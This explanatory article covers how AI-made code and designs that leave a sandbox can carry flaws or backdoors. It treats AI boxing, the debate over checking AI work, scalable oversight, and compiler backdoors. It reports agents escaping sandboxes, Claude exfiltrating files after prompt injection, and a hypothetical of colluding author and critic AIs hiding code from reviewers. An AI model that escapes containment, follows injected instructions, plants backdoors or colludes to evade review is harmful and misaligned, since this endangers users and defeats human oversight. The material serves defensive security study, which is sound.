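# Harmful code, designs and research results that leave an AI system's sandbox

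## What a sandbox confines and what leaves it

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and devices a running program can reach. Security engineers use sandboxes to run software they have no reason to trust, such as a program of unknown origin that may contain a virus. AI companies now use them for AI agents, which are language models that write code, run commands and edit files over many steps with little supervision. As long as the sandbox works, an agent that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has manipulated, can damage only what its operators placed inside.

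Most of what an agent makes in a sandbox is meant to leave it. For example, a developer adds the agent's code to a product, an engineer sends its circuit design to a factory, or a mathematician builds on its theorem. An *artifact* is anything an AI system produces that people use after the session ends. Its *author* is the person or AI system that produced it, and its *release* is the step at which it leaves the sandbox and people run it, build it or rely on it elsewhere. The sandbox restricts the author but not the released artifact, so a defective artifact can do harm in places its author could never reach.

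### How a sandbox works

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the basic mechanism for running several programs on one computer while keeping each out of the others' memory. Hardware between the processor and the memory holds two numbers. The base is the lowest address the running program may use, and the bound is the number of locations it may use from there. The hardware checks every memory reference and blocks any outside this range. A program that could change the numbers could escape these limits, so the processor keeps an extra bit that must be on for them to change. Only a trusted program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. Any other program can turn it on only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at the same time. Adding similar controls on storage, input and output gives each program what amounts to its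 own computer, called a virtual machine.

The supervisor's modern counterpart is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which gives programs access to files, memory and network connections. Sandboxes for AI agents differ mainly in how they use it. Under process isolation, the agent runs as an ordinary process on the machine, and the kernel refuses any request that a written policy does not allow. A container gives a group of processes its own file tree, process list and network, so the processes cannot see the rest of the machine. A virtual machine runs a second kernel just for the confined program. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) puts process isolation and containers in one class because both share the host's kernel, and adds another class for sandboxes whose boundary lies inside a language runtime, the software that executes programs written in a given language.

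A program can escape from a container through a single vulnerability in the shared kernel, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), whereas a program in a virtual machine would have to break out through the monitor software that runs the machine. A tool called gVisor offers a middle option by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, which makes programs run somewhat slower. AI developers use several of these methods at once. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a gVisor container for code that Claude models run in the chat product, process isolation for the coding agent Claude Code, and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work.

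An agent's sandbox needs separate controls on files and on the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents the two together because an agent that can read a private file does much less damage if it cannot send the file anywhere. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in the cloud, a setup phase can use the network to install the packages the task needs. The agent then works offline unless the user enables network access. Passwords and other secrets are available only during setup.

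These controls work only if every relevant effect passes through them, a condition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states for agents in particular. Designers can easily miss one. Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. An outside party then reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed every request, as it was configured to do, because each went to an approved address.

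Many agents run without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 agent users had one. Many of the survey's 80 respondents came from Prasakis's own network, and Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal.

### Authority and least privilege

A running program's *authority* is what it is permitted to read, change or send. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the authority its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, who listed it among eight design principles, gave mainly practical reasons for it. The rule limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse.

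A sandbox applies this rule to the AI system that writes the software. Cowork's credentials, for example, stay in the password store of the user's computer and never enter the virtual machine, so no error or manipulation inside the machine can expose them. Applying the rule to the finished software is a separate task, and often a harder one, because that software has to work with real data to be useful.

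The central argument about released work follows from these definitions:

1. A sandbox limits the author's authority while the author works.
2. After release, the artifact runs with the authority of whoever runs it.
3. The harm that a defective artifact can do depends on the authority with which it runs.
4. The sandbox never touched that second authority, so confining the author sets no limit on the harm the artifact can do.

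The second step matters most, and it has been well known in computer security for fifty years. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the user who borrows a program that somebody else wrote. When the user runs it in the ordinary way, the program has all of the user's permissions, whatever permissions its writer had. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a study of computers that hold secrets at several levels, makes the same observation about Trojan horses, programs with a hidden harmful function. A person with a low clearance can install one, and it can usually run at any higher level. Restricting programs to the level where they were installed would make this harder, but it would also make legitimate software inconvenient to install. In *Sandbox security*, its guidance for developers, OpenAI applies the point to AI and says that code an agent generates can access the files, credentials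 and network of its environment. After release, the code runs in somebody else's environment.

A sandbox makes some deliberate attacks through an AI system's output harder to target. A system that has never seen a production password cannot hide it in the code, and a system with no outside contact cannot coordinate with anyone while it works. But the system usually has to read a product's source to write code that fits into it, and the source shows which functions handle money or personal data.

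Authority has to be defined more loosely for artifacts other than software. A theorem has no permissions, so its authority depends on how much other work relies on it, while a circuit's depends on what the finished chip controls.

### A function for a payment service

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a function that issues refunds. The agent works in a virtual machine with no network access, using a copy of the payment service's source code and invented customer accounts for testing. Nothing it does there can move money or reveal anything about a customer, and the arrangement is close to ideal by the standards of least privilege.

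The function passes its tests, and the company adds it to the payment service in *production*, the live systems that serve real users. The function now runs with the service's permissions, so it can read customer accounts, order transfers and open network connections.

Now suppose the function has a bug. If the bank doesn't reply to a refund order within five seconds, the function sends the order again. When the bank received the first order but was slow to reply, the customer is refunded twice. If the service handles 10,000 refunds a day, averaging $50 each, and one reply in 500 is late, the company loses $1,000 a day. The tests didn't catch the bug because the sandbox contained no bank, and so produced no slow replies.

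Or suppose that the function has a hidden branch that sends the customer list to an outside address when an order carries one particular reference number. If those lines had run in the sandbox, the list would have contained only invented people, and there would have been no network to send it over. In production, the same lines expose every customer. A harmless run in a sandbox therefore reflects both how the function behaves and how little there was to harm, and the second does not hold in production.

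### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists recognised early that a confined program's permitted output can carry something unwanted. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the program could still leak it. The program could write to a file that the owner reads later, vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program picks up a signal from the system's speed, or encode the data in the bill.

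Nobody can simply block the bill, because the owner needs a copy in order to charge the customer. Lampson called this a legitimate channel, distinct from storage and from covert channels such as the load on the system. Shmatikov's lecture slides on the note, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe legitimate channels as "declared outputs". Lampson offered two remedies. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To close it entirely, the customer must determine what goes into the bill, which is feasible when the owner publishes its rates and the customer can do the calculation.

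Neither remedy carries over well to code. A source file of 200 lines with 40 characters each has room for 64,000 bits, at eight bits a character, and nobody can shrink it to tens of bits and still have a program. A customer who could determine every character in advance would have no need of an author. (Some proposals to box a superhuman system do take the restrictive route, and accept only answers that people can check.)

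Lampson's analysis is also limited here because he worried about data going to the service's owner, whereas a released artifact goes to the customer. His definition of confinement expressly allows a program to send information to its caller, so returning a harmful function to the person who asked for it doesn't violate confinement.

Lampson recognised the related danger that a service may fail to "perform as advertised", but he knew of no general technical solution "short of program certification". He set the problem aside, remarking that a dissatisfied customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence for claiming restitution. That evidence is of some use when the output is a wrong figure on a page, but less when it is a program that behaves correctly for months, or when the harm is a leak that leaves no wrong answer behind. His note also gives a clear reason why the sandbox does not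 accompany a program when it is released. Lampson pointed out that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself.

### Flaws, backdoors and escapes

A *flaw* is a property of an artifact, accidental or deliberate, that makes it fail or do harm. A *backdoor* is a flaw that someone planted deliberately to give hidden access or to change the artifact's behaviour when it receives a chosen signal. The double refund is an accidental flaw and the hidden branch is a backdoor. Both run with the payment service's full authority, so the worst possible outcome does not depend on whether the flaw was deliberate.

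Intent matters a great deal for detection, however, because testing that gives decent assurance against accidental flaws can give almost none against a competent saboteur. Each additional realistic test has some chance of hitting an accidental flaw, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose to activate it with a signal that no tester would think of. If the signal is one particular 64-bit number, a random test has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of setting it off.

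An agent escaping its sandbox is a different problem from users carrying an artifact out of it. An agent that escapes exceeds its authority during the session. In July 2026, a system of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Prasakis recounts that the system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities until it reached the internet. Anthropic reports that its own models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The remedy for escapes is a better sandbox, but a stronger virtual machine would not help when users take an artifact out through the intended exit. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair placed the important boundary between the agent's working environment and the environment where its output will eventually run.

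People can also carry something across that boundary and run it without deciding to. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run a command the stranger had put in the settings file. The reports concerned human attackers, but an agent's output folder can also contain a settings file.

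### What is left after release

Once an artifact leaves the sandbox, three safeguards remain: people can limit its authority, judge it, or trust its author. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed all three for borrowed programs. They argued that a borrower cannot be sure a program does not misuse data without auditing it completely, but that auditing everything would be unbearably expensive for most organisations. They recommended confining the program as it runs instead. A borrower who neither audits nor confines the program needs "a certain amount of faith" in whoever provided it.

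These limits would prevent one of the refund function's harms but not the other. The company could run the function as a separate process that can order refunds of up to $200 and read only the order in question. The backdoor could then not send out the customer list, because the process would have no access to it. The function could still issue double refunds, because it needs the authority to order refunds to do its job.

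Judging the artifact can catch both. Methods range from having a colleague read the code, through tests, to *formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that an artifact meets its *specification* (a precise statement of what it must do) for all inputs. Judging takes effort, and reviewers' attention can lapse. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Those requests were for actions during a session, and reviewing finished code is a different task, but people who review large volumes of AI-written code probably become less attentive too. Monitoring the function in production is also a way of judging the artifact, but it may stop the losses only after some have occurred.

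Trusting the author takes the least effort per artifact and is the hardest to justify. An author with no ill intent can still do harm on someone else's behalf. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Trusting an AI author therefore also means trusting everything it reads, including requests from its legitimate users.

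The most important safeguard varies from case to case. Cases differ in what confined the AI system, what left the sandbox, who or what evaluated that output before people used it, and what authority it had in use. The refund function was source code written in a virtual machine without a network. It was evaluated with tests in which the bank always replied on time, and then ran with the full authority of a payment service.

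## Proposals to confine a superhuman system and use only checked answers

AI boxing means confining an AI system that may be far more capable than its operators and tightly limiting what it can tell them. Its proponents usually assume that the system would do serious harm if it could, so they treat even a correct answer as a possible means of attack. Lampson's customer could make a bill safe by calculating it independently, but a superhuman system is worth running only for answers that nobody can work out independently. These proposals therefore look for answers that people can at least check.

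The simplest proposal is the oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Its operators check each answer and decide what to do with it, but they are also the only part of the outside world that the system can influence. In informal experiments where one person played the confined system and another its keeper, the keeper agreed to open the box surprisingly often. Armstrong and his co-authors examined several methods of control and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

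### Christiano's encrypted box

In December 2010 Paul Christiano, later a leading researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published two designs on the web forum LessWrong. In both, a program checks each answer, and only answers that pass reach a person.

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) deals mainly with the confinement. A computer gives off heat and radiation as it works, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superhuman system could do with them. He proposed using homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the secret key is 7 and the owner encrypts a number by multiplying it by 7, so 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. A stranger who doesn't know the key can add 21 and 35 to get 56, which the owner divides by 7 to get the right sum, 8. Anyone could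 break this cipher, and it handles little besides addition. But the cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that a secure scheme can handle any computation, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it seems.

The design works as follows:

1. The operators encrypt the AI system and run it in that form, well away from the secret key.
2. The system writes its answer, which is encrypted too.
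3. The operators destroy the system and run the checking program on the encrypted answer.
4. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the answer passed.
5. If it passed, they go on to use the answer. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

The argument that this box holds is by contradiction. If running the encrypted system had an effect outside the box that a computer could detect, an observer could use the effect to tell the system apart from a harmless encrypted program. But good encryption makes any two programs of the same length indistinguishable to anyone without the key, so such an effect would mean the encryption had been broken. The key remains a weakness, because calculations that use it also give off radiation. For especially cautious operators, Christiano suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer.

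*FHE can't save us*, a later post on LessWrong, estimates that encrypted computing takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computing. At those rates, a computation that normally takes an hour would take between six weeks and 114 years on the same machine.

The design also requires the confined system to produce a second AI that is "certifiably friendly", meaning that a program can verify that its behaviour would be safe for humanity. Christiano accepted that writing such a program was probably incredibly difficult, though he thought it easier than building a friendly AI directly. The confined system would have to supply a proof along with its design, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A commenter replied that people were very unlikely to be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves.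 The techniques the commenter had in mind would keep an AI friendly as trusted programmers developed it and as it modified itself, but they wouldn't work on a finished system from an enemy. A defender of the design agreed that its weak point was the friendliness test, not the quarantine.

### The genie and the filter

Christiano's second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), assumes that the AI is securely boxed and asks what can safely be let out. He imagines a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The owner can free the genie into another world or destroy it, and the genie cares more about which of these happens than about harming anyone. The owner can also summon new genies at will.

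Christiano rejected the obvious filter, which lets through every answer that solves the problem and blocks the rest, because it tests only whether an answer is correct and leaves the genie free to choose everything else about it. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might also encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

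His second filter hides the answer and reports only whether the genie found one. The genie has ten minutes, and the report always comes when they end, so the genie can't send a signal through timing either. The owner gets one bit per genie and can build a full answer from many such bits. Suppose the valid solutions are 0110, 1011 and 1101. The owner asks one genie for a solution of length 1, the next for one of length 2, and so on until the fourth genie succeeds. The owner then asks another genie for a solution of length 4 that begins with 0, and it succeeds. The next fails to find one that begins with 00, so the owner tries 01, which works. A few more questions lead to 0110, the first solution in numerical order, which no single genie chose.

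A genie cannot fake a success, because the filter reports a solution only if it is valid. A genie can cheat only by failing on purpose, and the owner destroys every genie that fails. If each genie cares most about its own survival, it will succeed whenever it can.

This procedure needs about two questions for every bit of the solution. Christiano also described a faster version that would extract a trillion-bit proof in about 80 questions. The owner first finds the right length by repeated halving, which takes about 40 questions because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random requirements, each ruling out about half of the remaining solutions, and uses about 40 more questions to find how many requirements leave only one. The last genie can then send its whole solution through the filter, because no other solution would pass.

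Commenters found the flaw in the scheme's incentives. In the small example, suppose that 1101 contains a message that would help a later system escape. A genie asked for a solution beginning with 0 could fail on purpose, and the search would move on to solutions beginning with 1. It could then reach 1101, which the filter would correctly accept as a valid solution. The genie that failed would be destroyed, but the others might gain. Christiano replied at first that no genie would make the sacrifice, given what he had assumed about its preferences. His critics argued that genies able to predict one another's reasoning could coordinate without communicating and in effect act as a single agent. He came to agree and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

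### How much freedom a check leaves

Christiano's distinction between a correct answer and a harmless one can be quantified by counting the answers that would pass the check. If *n* answers would pass, the author has log₂(*n*) bits of freedom in choosing among them. One acceptable answer leaves the author 0 bits, and four leave 2 bits. An author who can submit any one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, one for each bit in the file.

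Tests reduce the last figure slowly. A test that half of the remaining candidates would pass removes one bit, so 1,000 such tests would still leave 7,999,000 bits. Real tests are much stricter, since most random files aren't programs, but a working program can still be written in a great many ways. Suppose a programmer makes 200 independent choices between two equally good options, such as which of two unrelated lines comes first. Those choices alone give 200 bits of freedom, enough to hide a 25-character message in a program that does exactly what it should.

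If the author can decline to answer, silence counts as one more option, and the freedom becomes log₂(*n* + 1), which is one bit even when the correct answer is unique. The genies exploited this bit. Freedom also adds up over a series of questions. If operators ask 100 questions with four options each, they give the author 200 bits, as many as the programmer had.

A system with little freedom to choose its answer can still do harm. Christiano pointed out that almost every cure for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case a cure picked at random would be as deadly as one picked by an enemy. A single bit can also have serious consequences if it decides whether a power station shuts down. The calculation measures only how far the system can steer the result, so the owner still has to ask whether a typical correct answer would be safe.

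Restricting the output in these ways also makes it less useful. If the operators write four options themselves, the system can't return a fifth that they overlooked, and its answer carries at most 2 bits of information. A unique answer can be much more informative, as when a long proof teaches mathematicians a great deal even though no line could have been different. But few practical tasks have a unique answer, and the operators have to state the task so precisely that a program can recognise a solution.

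Christiano's procedure would also take away the freedom a good programmer needs to handle problems that the customer forgot to mention. If the company that wanted a refund function asked for the shortest one that passes its tests, the author would have almost no freedom to hide a backdoor, but the function would also contain nothing that the tests didn't require. Since no test involved a slow bank, it would have no protection against paying a refund twice.

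A similar trade-off applies to what the system is allowed to know. A system that proves theorems needs no information about people. One that designs medicines has to know human biology, and one that advises a government has to know how people think, and that knowledge would also help it manipulate them.

In the discussion of the encrypted box, one commenter proposed having the confined system write a textbook, with exercises, that would teach people to build a friendly AI and fully understand why it worked. The reply was that anyone seriously worried about such a system should be very afraid of letting it write a book for people to read. A textbook could convey far more than an answer of a few bits, but its readers would be in the same position as the oracle's keeper.

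### Whether people can check the answers that matter

*AGI Ruin*, an edited version of a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people cannot check any plan powerful enough to matter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do and may go far beyond it. Yudkowsky expects that within a couple of years of the first dangerous AGI, several other developers will be able to build one. He compares a safe but weak system to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop any of them from destroying the world.

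For Yudkowsky, then, an output matters if it makes possible a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His usual example, which he doesn't recommend as a plan, is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. His argument about checking runs roughly as follows:

1. If people could work out how to perform a pivotal act, they could do it now, without AGI.
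2. They can't, so a plan for one has to make use of facts about the world that they don't know.
3. The plan's consequences depend on those facts, so people can't foresee them all by studying the plan.
4. People therefore can't establish that the plan is safe before they carry it out.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with an air conditioner. A person in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. He adds that an AI whose every plan people could fully understand would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

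Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and certainly overconfident, about checking their work. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. He also disliked the idea of a pivotal act, and he counted AI contributions to alignment research among the outputs that matter.

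A small example supports each of them in turn. Suppose a delivery firm asks for a round trip that visits 20 towns and covers less than 1,000 km. There are about 60 million billion possible routes, and finding a short one can take a lot of work. Checking one takes a minute or two, because a clerk only has to tick off the towns and add up 20 distances. The clerk doesn't need to know how the route was found. Christiano's claim fits this case very well.

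It fits less well if the firm asks for the shortest round trip. The clerk can still add up the distances but must also show that no other route is shorter, and no quick general method for that is known. Whether checking is easy therefore depends on what the author claims. The same problem came up with Christiano's genie scheme when a commenter proposed asking for the shortest proof, together with a second proof that no shorter one exists. The reply was that the genie probably couldn't supply the second proof even if it was very intelligent.

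Yudkowsky's concern applies when the author knows something that the clerk doesn't. Suppose that 1,024 round trips are under 1,000 km, which gives the author ten bits of freedom, and that some of them cross a bridge too weak for a loaded van. A hostile author who knows about the bridge can choose one of those routes, and the clerk will approve it. A clerk who had heard about the bridge could easily check for it, but knowing what to check is difficult, and presumably becomes more so as the author's knowledge outstrips the clerk's.

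Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that checking a plan means foreseeing all its consequences. That standard is reasonable for a plan to transform the world, but too strict for many artifacts. A program can check every step of a formal proof without predicting how mathematicians will use the theorem, and chip designers can verify that two circuits behave identically. The second assumption is that only pivotal acts matter. But a refund function matters to the company that uses it, and it depends on nothing harder to understand than how banks operate. So even if Yudkowsky is right about pivotal acts, people may still be able to check the ordinary output of AI systems.

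Christiano's argument depends on experience with human authors, who mostly want their work to succeed. A hostile author can put a flaw where reviewers are least likely to look, just as a saboteur can choose a signal that no tester would try. Even when the author is honest, reviewers are at a disadvantage because they have to deal with whatever constructions the author used, while a programmer can stick to those she understands. Many programmers would rather write a piece of code than vouch for somebody else's.

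How much this matters depends on whether reviewers can tell when they don't understand a design. If an engineer knows she can't follow one, she can reject it or ask for an explanation, and the company loses only some useful work. The harm comes from designs she wrongly believes she understands. Christiano's position therefore requires reviewers to notice what they don't understand, even when a more capable author is trying to hide it from them.

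John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later argued that this one disagreement accounts for many others. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that changing only his assumption about how easy it is to verify a solution would make his views about AI look mostly like Christiano's. His examples include buying an air conditioner, running a large bureaucracy and delegating alignment research to AI, all of which require someone to judge work that they didn't do and perhaps couldn't do. His argument helps explain why the two sides reach different conclusions from the same facts, but it doesn't show which assumption is correct.

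A second reply concerns timing. Some plans would use early AI systems to defend against later ones, which requires a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, thought it might be difficult to stop at that point. If progress through that range of ability is fast, reviewers may be able to check AI research only for a short time, even if Christiano is right about how easy checking is.

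### Scalable oversight

People who expect unaided checking to fail have mostly tried to improve the checkers. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge on their own. In the most direct version, one AI system looks for flaws in another's work and reports them to a human reviewer. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them. Other versions break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

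These methods assume only that, with the same AI assistance, people are better at evaluating work than at producing it. This assumption is weaker than Christiano's because it does not require unaided people to be able to verify what a superhuman system produces.

Suppose the refund function is part of a change of 10,000 lines. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 50 hours to review it all. An AI critic points out the line that causes double refunds when the bank is slow. Finding the flaw may take superhuman knowledge of software and banking, but the reviewer can confirm it in a few minutes by reading the line and running the function against a simulated slow bank. A reviewer who had never thought about slow banks also learns what to look for, which the clerk in the bridge example didn't know.

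A report of no flaws is much harder to use, because the reviewer can't tell whether the critic looked carefully and found nothing, missed something, or kept quiet on purpose. Christiano's filter had the same limitation. A genie that claimed success had to show a solution, but nobody could tell whether one that failed had really tried. In both arrangements, the system that does the work can deceive people only by staying silent. Developers can reward a critic for every flaw that reviewers confirm, much as the owner of the bottle freed the genies that succeeded.

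People also dispute whether such a reward would be enough. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems can coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, so an author and its critic may behave as a single agent. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could hide in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. The checker would find the code, see that it stood to gain, and approve the design. The 2010 commenters had raised much the same objection to the genies, and Christiano had given up the scheme because of it.

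The objection applies most strongly to systems that can predict each other reliably and whose goals extend long after the review. Developers can also test a critic by giving it code in which they have planted flaws and counting how many it reports. If it reports 95 out of 100, reviewers have some reason to believe that code it doesn't flag is free of similar flaws. The test is less informative if the critic can tell planted flaws from real ones, since it could report all the planted ones and ignore the rest.

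## When the program that runs is not the source that was reviewed

Reviewers usually check software by reading its source code, the text that a programmer or an AI system writes. A program called a compiler then translates the source into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs and hardly anyone reads. If the compiler changes what the code does, a reviewer can approve every line of a payment service's refund function and still be wrong about what the service will do.

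Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls an executable *corrupted* if it doesn't correspond to its supposed source. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed how someone could deliberately corrupt executables and leave no trace in the source. In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor into xz Utils, a Linux compression package, by exploiting a simpler mismatch between the code people could inspect and the code they built and ran.

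### Thompson's compiler

Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, gave the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) when he received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He started with two simpler tricks and built up to what he called the cutest program he ever wrote.

One trick is to write a program that prints its own source code. An English instruction can do much the same: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. The instruction can also include another task. If both halves begin with *Feed the cat, then write the following twice*, the reader feeds the cat and writes a copy of the instruction that also says to feed the cat.

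The other trick lets a compiler contain information that no longer appears in its source. Unix programmers wrote their C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. Suppose the compiler can't handle `\v` yet. A programmer adds a rule to its source that turns `\v` into 11, compiles the source, and installs the result. She can then rewrite the rule so that it turns `\v` into `\v`. This works because the installed compiler replaces the second `\v` with 11 as it compiles the rule. Every later compiler will contain the number for the same reason.

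Thompson combined the tricks to put a backdoor into `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords:

1. He added code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of `login` and compiles it so that it also accepts a password known to Thompson.
2. He added more code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the new compiler. This part works like the instruction about the cat.
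3. He compiled the altered source with the ordinary compiler and installed the result as the official one.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source of the compiler got a compiler with both additions, which would also put a backdoor in `login` when compiling its clean source. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have chosen another program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode, where a flaw would be even harder to detect.

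Confining the compiler would not have helped, because Thompson's compiler needed only the permissions any compiler needs to read source code and write an executable. Wheeler points out that intrusion detection tools have trouble with this attack for the same reason. The harm comes later, when `login` runs with the authority to admit anyone to the machine.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell had published the idea ten years earlier, in a security evaluation of Multics, an early multi-user operating system. They observed, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that a trap door in the compiler for the language PL/I could survive recompilation because the compiler was itself written in PL/I. They thought such a trap door was more complex than others but "quite practical to implement". Thompson acknowledged that he had first read of the possibility in an Air Force document on Multics, though he could no longer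 find the reference.

Thompson also tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. Wheeler's dissertation reported that the group never detected the attack, but he corrects this on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by one byte every time the group recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until they broke the part that copied itself. Thompson wasn't sure whether they ever realised what they had found.

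This kind of backdoor is also somewhat fragile. If programmers rewrite `login` heavily enough, the compiler may no longer recognise it, and the backdoor disappears at the next compilation. Wheeler doesn't find this very reassuring, since an attacker could plant several backdoors that depend on different parts of the system.

Criminals have succeeded with a cruder version. In 2015, iPhone app developers downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The counterfeit added malicious code to whatever they built, and reading an app's source would not have revealed it. The security company FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. The counterfeit didn't need to copy itself into later compilers, because enough developers used it directly.

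### Reproducible builds

The obvious way to check an executable is to compile the source again and compare the two files. This requires a *reproducible build*, in which the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time of compilation or the name of the build folder in the file. Wheeler tried to recreate the copy of GCC, a widely used compiler, that came with Fedora, a distribution (packaged version) of Linux. He found it difficult even with help from Red Hat, because distributors don't always record exactly how they built a program.

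Where rebuilding works, it reveals when someone has swapped or altered an executable after reviewers approved the source. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, malware in the build process inserted a backdoor into its Orion product. Wheeler recommends independent rebuilding as a defence against such attacks. A second organisation that compiled the same source on a clean machine would have got a different file and known that something was wrong.

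People who rely on a reproducible build still have to trust the source and every tool the builders share. If ten organisations compile `login` with Thompson's compiler, all ten get identical executables that contain the backdoor.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method removes most of the need to trust a shared compiler. Henry Spencer sketched it in a short posting in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details, proved formally that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

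The method depends on the difference between a program and its output. Two C compilers that translate a program for printing the result of 2 + 2 will almost certainly produce different executables, but both executables will print 4. If the program they translate is itself a compiler, the two executables will again differ, but they should still give the same output for the same input. That output is another executable, so the two outputs can be compared bit for bit.

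Suppose a company wants to check its compiler, A. The developers claim to have made A by compiling its source, S, with a compiler that they had also built from S. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It compiles S with an unrelated compiler, T, and gets an executable, B.
2. It compiles S again, this time with B, and gets an executable, C.
3. It compares C with A.

If the developers' claim is true, A came from a compiler that does the same thing as B, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, the comparison fails, because the additions are in neither S nor T and so are not in C. If the developers built A with another version of their compiler, the company uses that version's source in the first step. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, the comparison may fail only because of an accidental difference, such as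 a recorded time.

Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler translated a factorial function exactly as the uncorrupted version did. But when it compiled a toy login program written to return "This is the CORRECT login", the resulting executable returned "INCORRECT". The method exposed the difference between the corrupted compiler and its source. When Wheeler tested GCC, a far larger compiler, the method found no difference.

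The company still has to trust T, but only for this test. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing in it affects the test. The company can choose T after the attacker has acted, or write its own, so to pass the test an attacker has to corrupt compilers he may not know about. The machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files need the same limited trust.

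This method gives more protection when the compilers have less in common. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler designed as a safe starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, got identical results on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this as the first publicly acknowledged use of his method by others, but thought it added only limited confidence because all three versions were GCC and the distributions shared many components. The developers later added a different compiler, tcc.

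A perfect match shows that people can learn what a compiler does by reading its source, but somebody still has to read it to check that the compiler is harmless. Even a careful reader can miss something, since programmers have held contests for writing harmful code that looks innocent. Source is still much easier to read than machine instructions, and Wheeler's method lets reviewers rely on the source instead.

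### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils compresses files, and its library, liblzma, allows other programs to do so too. The project keeps its source in a public repository, where anyone can see each change. It also publishes an archive of every new version, from which distributions can build their own packages. The archives for version 5.6.0, from late February 2024, and version 5.6.1, from 9 March, contained a backdoor, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported.

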